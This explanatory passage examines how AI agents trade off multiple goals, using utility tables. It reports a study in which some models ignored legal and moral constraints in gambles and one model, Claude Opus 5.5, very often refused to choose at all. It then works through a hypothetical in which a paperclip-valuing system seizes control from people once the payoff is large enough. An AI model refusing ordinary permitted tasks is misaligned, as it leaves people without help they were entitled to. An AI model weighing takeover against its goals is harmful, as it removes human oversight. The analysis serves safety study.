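Some evidence suggests that current models struggle with this balance. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, many of the newest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, treated risky choices as pure arithmetic and gave surprisingly little consideration to legal or moral constraints. Claude Opus 5 considered such details more, while Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose at all. The gambles all had even odds, so they don't show how models would treat a small chance of breaking an important rule.

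### Several terminal goals at once

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Whether that is true depends on how the goals combine. Suppose an agent divides its resources between two things, x and y, and wants both for their own sake.

| Agent's utility | Division of 12 units (x, y) | Division of 12,000 units (x, y) |
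|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln y | 6, 6 | 6,000, 6,000 |
| x + 3 ln y | 9, 3 | 11,997, 3 |
| 1.01x + y | 12, 0 | 12,000, 0 |

The first agent always divides its resources equally between x and y. The second spends 3 units on y and the rest on x, because each further unit does more good if spent on x. As this agent gets richer, nearly all its resources go to x. The third spends everything on x, even though it values x only 1% more than y.

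The shape of the utility function also determines how much harm a wrong weight does. Suppose the agent with the 12 units did count health and friendship, but gave them only a tenth of the right weight. With logarithmic utility, it would devote 5.45 units each to food and housing and 0.55 each to health and friendship, and people's utility would be 2.18. That is well below the 4.16 they started with but not catastrophic, even though the agent optimises perfectly. If resources grew tenfold, so would the amount of health. If the agent's utility were instead a weighted sum of the amounts, a tenth of the right weight would be as bad as none.

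Sometimes the agent can't divide its resources because its goals conflict outright. Suppose a system gives a value of 1 to every million paperclips and 1,000 to people keeping control of their future. It will take over once doing so would bring it more than a billion extra paperclips. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* calls this "rapid swamping". A larger weight on people's control helps, but even with a weight of a million, the system will take over once that would bring it more than a trillion extra paperclips.

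Limiting the total value of paperclips works better. If any number of them is worth at most 100, and people keeping control is worth 1,000, paperclips can never outweigh control, however capable the system becomes. But the system would still accept almost a 10% risk of people losing control to go from no paperclips to as many as it could want.
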